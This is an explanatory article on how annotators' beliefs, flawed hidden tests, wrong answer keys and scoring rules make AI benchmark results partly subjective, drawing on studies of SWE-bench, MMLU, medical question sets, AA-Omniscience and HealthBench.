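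Geva and colleagues also tested the model on items by people whose work it had not seen in training. They used five groups of five less productive writers per benchmark, and compared the result for each group with that for a random test set of the same size.

| Benchmark | Items | Writers | Accuracy without tag | Accuracy with tag | Change on unseen writers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
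| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The tag raised accuracy on all three benchmarks, although the gain on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant. Accuracy on questions by unseen writers fell for every group of writers in OpenBookQA, but results on the other two benchmarks were mixed. The largest drop is less certain than it looks because that group wrote only about 44 questions, less than 1% of OpenBookQA.

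The writers unseen in training might have written harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues took the five most productive writers in each benchmark and moved some of each writer's items from the test set to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests the model had needed to learn the writer's style. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, which has more writers and far more items. The model could also often recognise the most productive CommonsenseQA writers from their text alone.

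In Parmar and colleagues' experiments, the model had trained on the same benchmark used to test it, so current general-purpose systems probably gain less from writers' habits. Their scores still depend on what each writer considered correct.

### Annotators' beliefs and the label "toxic"

Annotators' political and moral beliefs affect whether they judge a text to be offensive. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and five contained swear words. Participants then answered questionnaires about their attitudes.

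Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which means the scale accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings. Racism ratings also tended to be higher among annotators who believed more strongly that hate speech is harmful (a correlation of 0.53) and lower among those who were more conservative (−0.44). Annotators' race mattered much less. Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants 3.59, and the two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of racism. A benchmark creator who balanced the annotator pool by race alone would therefore have failed to account for most of the differences in these ratings.

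The associations were weaker for other posts. Traditional values correlated at 0.25 with finding swear words offensive. Racist beliefs correlated at only 0.09 with rating posts in African American English as racist, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as both more offensive and more racist.

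Sap and colleagues asked annotators for their personal impressions. They acknowledge that detailed definitions could reduce the variation, but point out that other researchers have found bias against African American English even in datasets whose annotators received such definitions.

The choice between experts and ordinary people can also change many labels. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans judge the safety of a chatbot's final reply in 350 conversations with users who were trying to provoke it. The majority's verdict differed from that of in-house safety experts in 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. A safety filter that always agreed with the experts would score only 66% if the majority's verdicts were the answer key.

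Aroyo and colleagues first removed 19 of the 123 annotators for poor work, including people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Uniform labels usually indicate inattention, but they could also come from someone with a very strict or very relaxed idea of safety. The researchers say more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from errors and poor task design.

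### Slips, ambiguous wording and differing values

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to identify why annotators disagree without asking them to explain themselves. They distinguish three causes: an annotator misunderstands or mishandles the task, the safety rules are ambiguously worded, or the annotators hold different values.

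The first experiment measured disagreement among five language models acting as annotators: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three Qwen models from China's Alibaba. The models labelled chatbot replies from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, and every pair gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the replies. All the replies came from the category covering drugs, weapons and banned substances, and the models are now old. Their only instruction was to label each text "safe" or "unsafe", which left each model to interpret "safe" without a definition.

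To find out how the meanings differed, Oesterling and colleagues compiled 483 safety-related concepts, such as "weaponry" and "drug acquisition", and recorded which ones appeared in each text. They then fitted a short list of rules to each annotator's labels. Under GPT-4o's rules, for instance, a text is unsafe if it mentions weaponry, or both substances and ways of consuming drugs. Comparing two annotators' lists shows the concepts on which they differ.

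The researchers tested the method by instructing one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The rules recovered this difference from the labels alone. On new texts from BeaverTails, the fitted rules and a similar weighted version predicted between 71% and 83% of the five models' ordinary labels, which leaves a good deal of each annotator's behaviour unexplained.

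Oesterling and colleagues next applied the method to the DICES annotators, comparing each annotator's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some annotators had called a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. They were supposed to judge only the reply, so the researchers classed this as a mistake. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The instructions were unclear about whether that was acceptable, so the researchers attributed this disagreement to ambiguous wording.

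To study differences in values, researchers compared annotators from different demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot responded kindly before talking about Mount Everest. Millennials judged the reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, college-educated annotators objected to a suggestion to drink tea for a cough, which might count as medical advice, but annotators with less education did not.

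The rules show what people disagree about, but not why. The researchers had to judge the cause by comparing the rules with the instructions, and they admit that ambiguity and values often overlap. An annotator who dislikes a change of subject may have found the instructions unclear, or may believe that a chatbot should correct falsehoods. The data also appear to include the 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed, so some of the slips may be theirs. Each example of a group difference comes from one conversation, which is weak evidence about a generation or a level of education.

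### Should annotators be brought to agree?

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) observes that machine learning has long assumed a single true label for each item. On this view, disagreement is noise, and creators should reduce it with clearer guidelines, better training and stricter selection of annotators.

Much of the evidence supports them. In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study, annotators rejected many of their own labels when they reviewed them. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports a similar problem with sentences such as "She started the book", which leave out what she started doing. Typically only one label was correct, but annotators disagreed because they found it hard to imagine a scenario other than the obvious one. Treating all their answers as equally valid would have kept the wrong labels.

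Clearer guidelines might resolve even the disagreement over the parachute item. Two people can picture the same scene and choose different labels because one accepts a likely conclusion while the other requires a certain one. Under an early definition of the task, which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski quote, a conclusion counts if a typical reader would infer that it is "most likely true". ChaosNLI uses a stricter standard, "definitely correct". If annotators differ only over which standard to apply, the benchmark's creator can choose one and tell them.

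Perspectivism is the view that disagreement among annotators is information to keep. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which creators preserve each annotator's labels, from a strong form, in which they also use the disagreement to train and evaluate systems.

Perspectivists can reply that some disagreements remain even after measures to reduce noise. ChaosNLI's annotators had passed an entry test, and two separate groups of them divided in nearly the same way. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that such splits can reflect several legitimate readings of the same sentence. A guideline can make everyone choose the same reading, but agreement produced this way is not evidence that the other readings were wrong.

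The perspectivist case is even stronger when a label describes people's reactions. If 30% of readers find a joke offensive and 70% do not, there may be no further fact about its offensiveness for better-trained annotators to discover. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that systems trained and tested on merged labels may reproduce the majority's perspective. Error also doesn't seem to explain most disagreement about which chatbot answers are better. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples and pure error caused fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

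The noise view fits items on which annotators would accept a correction, such as the newspaper prices or the conversations where they judged the user instead of the chatbot. It also fits tests of whether a system follows a written policy. If a company forbids its chatbot from promoting brands, the people responsible for the policy can decide the unclear cases, even if annotators disagree with the rule.

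The right way to handle ambiguous sentences depends on the purpose of the test. Software that checks contracts may need a strict standard for what a sentence implies, but a test of everyday conversation should not penalise a system for a reading that half its users share. A more diverse annotator pool may not help much with ambiguous sentences. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) concerns a task in which annotators decide how two passages are connected when no word such as "because" makes the connection explicit. Researchers have not linked disagreement on this task to annotators' demographics, though they attribute some of it to ambiguous texts, unclear definitions and differences in background knowledge.

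Perspectivism suits judgements of offensiveness, and of safety where no policy settles the matter, but it doesn't determine whose perspectives a benchmark should include. In Sap and colleagues' study, people with stronger racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, so recruiting more of them would make those posts appear less toxic. A benchmark's creator can reasonably make the value judgement to exclude such annotators or give their answers less weight.

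## Do tasks with checkable answers escape the problem?

People may never agree on whether a joke is offensive, but anyone can run a program and see whether it works. Mathematics problems and exam questions also seem to have answers that don't depend on who labels them. If a benchmark includes only such tasks, the judgement of its creators and annotators should matter much less.

A correct answer can still be marked wrong. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* gives three reasons: the question may have several valid readings when the key accepts only one, the key may be wrong, or the scoring software may misread a correct answer, for example by accepting "4" but not "$4.00". Wrong keys and software misreadings are mistakes, while an ambiguous question may be either a mistake or a contested item.

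### How hidden tests grade a program

SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, takes its items from 12 open-source projects written in Python. The projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A developer who solves an issue submits a proposed change to the code, called a pull request, often with tests to show that the change works. The project's maintainers review the pull request and merge it if they are satisfied. Each SWE-bench item consists of an issue and the pull request that resolved it.

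An AI system gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the developer's fix, and writes its own patch, or set of changes, without seeing the tests. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the grading software then runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes on the developer's fix, so it shows whether the patch solves the issue. The second group passes both before and after the fix, so it shows whether the patch has broken anything else. The system earns its point only if the patch passes every test.

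Nobody has to judge whether a SWE-bench test passed, but developers wrote the tests to check one particular solution, sometimes after a discussion that the AI system can't read. For example, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether there was an explanation. The developers decided to leave the setting inactive and warn people that it would be removed. A patch that made the setting work would be a reasonable response to the issue, but it would fail because the SWE-bench test checks for the exact wording of the developers' warning.

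In 2024 OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators tried to remove such items. They had 93 developers rate 1,699 items from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. Three developers rated each item, and the team discarded it if even one gave it a 2 or 3. This rule is far stricter than a majority vote. If each developer wrongly flagged a sound item 10% of the time, independently of the others, the team would discard 27% of the sound items (1 − 0.9³). OpenAI accepted that the filtering probably removed too many items, in return for more confidence in those that remained.

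The developers flagged 38.3% of the items for vague issue descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, with many items flagged for both. The team removed 68.3% of the items in all and drew the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. OpenAI's model GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new one. Success rates also rose within groups of items of similar estimated difficulty, so the increase did not come only from a larger share of easy items. The model's score doubled because reviewers had decided which items were fair.

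### One developer's function name

Companies came to routinely report SWE-bench Verified scores when they released new models. By February 2026, though, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected the models' limitations. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each item, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the items (59.4%).

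In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions that weren't written in one specific way. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that weren't in the description. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

One of the narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of code. A user filed an issue complaining that the program ignored type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of value a variable holds, and asking for diagram entries such as "a : String". The developer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`. Another developer might have named it `read_type_hint`, or put the same code inside an existing function. But the hidden test file begins by loading `get_annotation`, and if no function has that name, Python stops with an error before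 checking any diagrams. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that draws correct diagrams can score zero.

The mistake was to reuse pylint's test to grade systems that had no way of knowing the function's name. The developer's choice of name was fine, and so was using it in a test inside pylint, where the function existed. A benchmark's creators could correct the mistake by adding the name to the description or by testing only the diagrams. Adding the name is still a subjective choice, because it also gives systems a hint about how to organise their solutions.

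The wide tests are easier to classify. In one item from SymPy, a library for algebra, the original pull request fixed three problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The item's description covers only one of them, a case in which the function overlooked zero as a root, but the tests cover all three. Models often fix the problem in the description and then fail the tests for the other two. Probably no one would defend this as a fair way to grade a patch.

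The 82 flawed items make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI picked items that o3 struggled with, and unfair tests are one reason it would struggle, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. This selection also makes overly lenient tests hard to find, because o3 would usually have passed them.

A model can pass an unfair test if it has already seen the developer's solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

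### Broken tasks in the replacement

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, but its creators also took them from the history of existing projects. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

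An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious items, which then went through two reviews. In one review, AI agents ran the tests, inspected the code and studied failed attempts, and a researcher then made the final decision, classing 200 items (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In the other, five software engineers examined each item and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken.

The auditors sorted the faults into four kinds. Some tests were too strict, some descriptions left out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, some descriptions pointed towards the wrong behaviour, and some tests covered too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The first three kinds make systems look worse than they are and the fourth makes them look better, so the share of broken tasks does not show whether a score is too high or too low.

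The engineers and the pipeline mostly agreed that an item was faulty, but they agreed less often on what the fault was. The engineers' most common label for an item the pipeline had flagged was never "not broken". Their choice of fault overlapped with the pipeline's in 74% of cases, and they were more likely to find several faults in one item. The largest difference was in low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline.

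Some of this disagreement is about standards. Reviewers have to decide how thorough a fix should be before they can say whether a test has low coverage, and how much a competent programmer should work out from the surrounding code before they can say whether a description is incomplete. One reviewer may think it unfair that an issue leaves out a naming rule, while another may point out that every neighbouring file follows it. OpenAI therefore gave its agents access to each project's code so that they could tell ordinary ambiguity from a missing requirement.

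The two reviews were not fully independent. The engineers had to form their own view first but could then consult the pipeline's analysis before choosing a label. Neither group reviewed the 445 items that the filter passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

A patch normally has to satisfy a project's maintainers as well as its tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, investigates how often patches that meet one standard also meet the other. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. Five models wrote the patches, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers decided whether to accept each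 patch or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written it.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rejections were probably over minor issues, since the maintainers rated around 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

METR allowed for this inconsistency by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, the projects' maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24.2 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points, so the choice to adjust for the maintainers' inconsistency changed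 the gap by more than ten points.

The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they did not solve the issue, broke other code, or were badly written, for example by being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. Better tests could in principle catch patches that don't work, but they would be less useful for judging style, on which good programmers disagree. A benchmark creator can reasonably ignore style when measuring whether a system can produce working code, but not when measuring whether it can contribute to a project. These are different constructs, and SWE-bench's hidden tests are a better measure of the first.

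METR does not conclude that the five models, all now old, were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without their projects' usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human patches.

One of METR's results seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. The maintainers also reviewed 31 AI patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's engineers had found unfair tests in most of the items they checked, but those items were hard for o3. METR's sample is also small enough to be consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. The two groups probably had different ideas of a valid patch, too. If a clumsy patch works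 but fails a test, an engineer who looks only at function will blame the test, while a maintainer who would have rejected the patch anyway will not.

### Wrong answers in exam keys

A multiple-choice exam avoids most of these complications because the system only has to pick a letter. MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, works this way. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reviewed a sample of its questions, now known as MMLU-Redux, and estimated that 6.49% of the full test, or about 900 questions, contains errors. The rate was much higher in virology, where more than 57% of the sampled questions had errors. The answer key was wrong for 30% of the sampled virology questions, and another 15% were unclear.

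Current models can help find wrong answer keys. On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published a comparison of 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and the key gave a different one, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). MMLU-Redux had already identified 34 of these keys as wrong. Yue and Vance found 29 more wrong keys and left six questions unresolved.

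The answer key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a third answer for the other.

One of the questions asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models were right, because in national accounts the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports. An economist could correct this key without making a value judgement.

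Looking for answer keys that every model disagrees with misses most of the wrong ones. All 12 models disagreed with only 34 of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, so the method would have missed the other 51, or 60%. If it misses the same share of errors in the questions that MMLU-Redux did not cover, the 29 wrong keys it found there imply a total of about 70, of which about 40 are still in place.

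Unanimous disagreement with an answer key does not prove that the key is wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines three sets of medical questions on which eight candidate answers from a language model all agreed. Between 13.4% and 22.3% of the unanimous answers did not match the key. Some of those keys may be faulty, but the answers that conflicted with them were also less stable. When the researchers supplied evidence against the agreed answer, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the cases where it had conflicted with the key, but in only 3.3% to 5.5% of the cases where it had matched.

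Models can agree on a wrong answer because they tend to make the same mistakes. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, but the answer key gave a different one. The researchers treated these questions only as candidates for human review. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. That fell to 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the questions to break the link between the models' answers.

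Yue and Vance used many recent models, and people checked the models' objections, so the 63 wrong keys are much firmer evidence than unanimity alone. But the method is best at finding clear mistakes. Models are more likely to split over a question with two good answers, and a question that splits them never enters the list. The small number of unresolved disputes is therefore a poor guide to how many contested items MMLU contains.

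### Wrong, outdated or open to argument

Including questions that divide the models is a better way to look for contested items. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 12 models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks, which draw on licensing exams, entrance exams, exam-preparation material and research abstracts. On 107 questions, no model's answer matched the key, and on 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer.

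Nananukul and Kejriwal then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the answer keys of 612 questions: the 107 that every model had missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 chosen at random from those that every model had solved. They did not tell Claude which group a question came from or how the other models had answered, and they had it pick its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined each of Claude's 136 objections and upheld 125.

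| Questions | Audited | Key wrong | Key outdated | Equally defensible alternative | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| All models wrong | 107 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| All models right | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 612 | 22 | 3 | 37 | 63 |

Only 25 of the 125 flagged questions had a wrong or outdated answer key, which a creator could simply replace. The other 100 were ambiguous, badly written or open to another good answer. These problems affected 90% of the flagged questions that divided the leading models and 71% of those that every model got wrong.

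Several of the questions that every model missed come from PubMedQA, in which a system reads a research abstract and answers a question with "yes", "no" or "maybe". One asks whether the Barthel index, a measure of how well patients manage everyday activities, is adequate on its own as a measure of outcome after a stroke. The answer key lists "yes", but all 12 models answered "no". Another asks whether counting follicles in the ovaries predicts the success of fertility treatment better than age and a hormone test do. The answer key lists "maybe", but all 12 models answered "yes". Researchers often hedge their findings, so whoever labels the abstract must decide how much hedging turns a "yes" into a "maybe".

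Other cases are simply careless mistakes. In a dental question from MedMCQA, which uses Indian medical entrance exams, one option reads "All buccal cusp are fo same size> all lingual cusp are of same size". A dentist could probably work out the intended statement, but the garbled text may explain why none of the models chose the answer in the key.

This audit's main weakness is that it relied on a model's judgement. No clinicians reviewed the 125 flagged questions, though the researchers have published them so that clinicians can. Claude, the auditor, may share other models' mistakes, and it may see two defensible answers only because it lacks the knowledge to rule one out. But it raised no objections to the 60 questions that every model had solved, so it wasn't finding fault at random. Removing all 125 questions would raise each model's score by two to three points and barely change their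 ranking.

### How much remains once the mistakes are fixed

The table below lists the repair for each kind of flaw, along with any decision that the creator would still have to make.

| Flaw | Repair | Remaining choice |
|---|---|---|
| Test accepts only one way of writing the solution | Test only what the program does, or state the required names | How much of the design to give away |
| Test checks unstated features | Complete the description or drop the test | How much a programmer should infer |
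| Test accepts an incomplete fix | Add tests | How thorough a fix must be, and whether style counts |
| Wrong or outdated key | Replace the answer | Usually none |
| Two equally defensible answers | Accept both, or remove the question | Which readings to count as defensible |

Mathematics comes closest to escaping the problem. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems written by mathematicians for the research group Epoch AI. A system submits a short program that returns its answer, and software checks the answer. In early second reviews of a random sample, Epoch AI found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June the figure was 42%. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

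Expert authors and reviewers had therefore missed most of the errors. But mathematicians can settle a dispute over a well-posed problem with a proof, and Epoch AI corrected 92% of the faulty problems instead of deleting them. After such corrections, the answer key should depend very little on individual opinion.

In the medical benchmarks, correcting the wrong and outdated answer keys would fix 25 of the 3,076 questions (0.8%). Clearer wording would fix some of the other 100 flagged questions (3.3%). The 37 with an equally defensible alternative answer (about 1.2% of the total) are the closest to truly contested questions. These are low estimates, because about 1,000 questions of intermediate difficulty were not audited. Even so, such questions would have to be several times more common to account for much of a typical score. They matter more when comparing two systems whose scores differ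 by one point.

Much more subjectivity remains in programming. Even if every test in SWE-bench were fair, so that any patch that passed would work, the project's maintainers might still reject it. Using the maintainers' decisions as the answer key instead would make a patch's score depend partly on which maintainer reviewed it, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches their projects had already merged.

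Even when answers can be checked reliably, a benchmark's creators still have to choose the problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, software that verifies every step of a proof, so a wrong answer key is impossible. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, selected the 68 from a list of 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other AI systems scored zero. A mathematician with different tastes could have picked 68 easier problems from the list, and the systems would probably have scored higher.

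## How do rubrics, judges and scoring rules favour one kind of answer?

Two benchmark creators who agree on every question and every correct answer can still disagree about which of two systems did better, because they award points differently. Suppose, for example, that model A answers all 100 questions on a factual test, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 52 right and 8 wrong, and responds "I don't know" to the other 40.

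A has higher accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, by 60% to 52%. But if the creator deducts p points for each wrong answer and nothing for declining, A scores 60 − 40p and B scores 52 − 8p. They tie when p is 0.25, and B scores higher under any larger penalty.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 52 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 20 | 44 |

The penalty p for a wrong answer also determines when a system should guess. A system with a probability q of being right gains an average of q − (1 − q)p points by answering, so it should answer only if q is greater than p / (1 + p). With no penalty, it should always guess. With a penalty of 0.25 it should answer when it is more than 20% sure, and with a penalty of 1 when it is more than 50% sure. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do to the people who use the system. A nurse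 can't take back a wrong dose, so a system used for dosing needs a higher penalty than one used to generate ideas, which people can discard if they're bad.

### Charging for wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark called AA-Omniscience to discourage guessing. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them for difficulty and ambiguity. Models take the test without search tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

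An LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The judge should mark "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect, and treat an admission of uncertainty as no attempt. The net score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A wrong answer loses one point, and a partially correct answer scores the same as declining to answer. Model A would score 20 and model B would score 44.

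Jackson and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong answer equal to the reward for a correct one. They acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The rest of those questions were answered partially correctly or not at all. Model A's rate is 100% and model B's is 17%. In the first results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus took first place with an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave less than half as many correct answers as GPT-5, but its hallucination rate was only 26%. From these figures, the net scores work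 out to about −6 for Haiku and about −10 for GPT-5.

Leading models in late 2026 still differ greatly in how often they guess. The results in the table below are for an updated set of questions and come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the benchmark's own page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Fable's hallucination rate, Opus's accuracy and the column of wrong answers are calculated from the other figures.

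| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 |

OpenAI's newest models guess about as often as Fable. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

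Fable leads under either rule because it can answer far more questions correctly than the others, so it has fewer occasions to guess. A low hallucination rate is not evidence of knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, lower than that of every model in the table except Gemini 4 Argon.

Opus and Carbon are a real example of models A and B. Opus gets more questions right, but Carbon has the higher net score and would stay ahead with any penalty above about 0.57 points per wrong answer. A benchmark creator who chose a penalty of half a point would rank Opus first.

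The choice can even affect which model comes first in the company's overall ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the latest version in October, it gave AA-Omniscience 15% of the total weight, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating. A day later, Carbon took the lead with 59 points to Opus's 58. If the 5% part is 100% minus the hallucination rate, moving that weight to accuracy would have lowered Carbon's score by about 1.5 points and raised Opus's by about 0.8, putting Opus first.

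A company can raise a net score without teaching its model many new facts. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The jump in OpenAI's net score came mainly from fewer wrong guesses. Readers may count that as progress in knowledge or in reliability, depending on what they wanted the test to measure.

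### Points for each item on a list

A few grading categories are enough for a short factual answer, but advice to a patient can be good or bad in many ways at once, so benchmark creators often grade it with a rubric. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that the model must answer. Arora, Wei and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark, report that 262 physicians wrote its rubrics, which contain 48,562 different criteria.

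Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative values for things a reply should not do. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score for a conversation is the sum of points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available.

A physician writing a rubric for replies to someone with chest pain might give 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 4 for asking whether the pain spreads to the arm and 2 for plain language, and subtract 9 for suggesting that they wait until morning. A one-line reply that tells the person in plain words to call an ambulance earns 12 of the 16 available points, or 75%. A longer reply that also asks about the arm earns 100%, although a frightened person might be better off with the short one.

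Rubrics of this kind tend to favour thorough answers, because each extra remark may meet another criterion and loses no points unless the physician included a penalty for it. Scores also depend on the weights the physician chose. If the question about the arm had been worth 8 points instead of 4, the short reply would have scored 60%.

OpenAI also asked physicians to judge whether replies met a smaller set of shared criteria. The physicians often disagreed, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as much as they agreed with one another. That is a good reason to let the model grade replies in place of a physician, but it doesn't settle which verdict is right when physicians disagree.

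In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) object to the physicians' role itself. They argue that criteria based on expert opinion can turn regional habits and personal quirks into the standard for everyone, and they would prefer to base the points on clinical guidelines and graded evidence. They are particularly concerned about poorer countries, where local guidelines may differ and neglected tropical diseases matter more. Guidelines would make the criteria easier to justify, but they also differ between countries and offer little help in deciding how many points to give for a reassuring tone.

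A benchmark's creator can also decide that some faults cancel all credit for an answer. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work with 120 private tasks, has three judges grade each document criterion by criterion. According to Artificial Analysis, a document with a material hallucination gets no credit in the current version, even if it meets every criterion. Under HealthBench's rule, credit earned elsewhere in a reply can offset a serious error. A lawyer who has to sign the document would probably prefer the stricter rule, while a developer looking for small improvements would learn more from partial credit.

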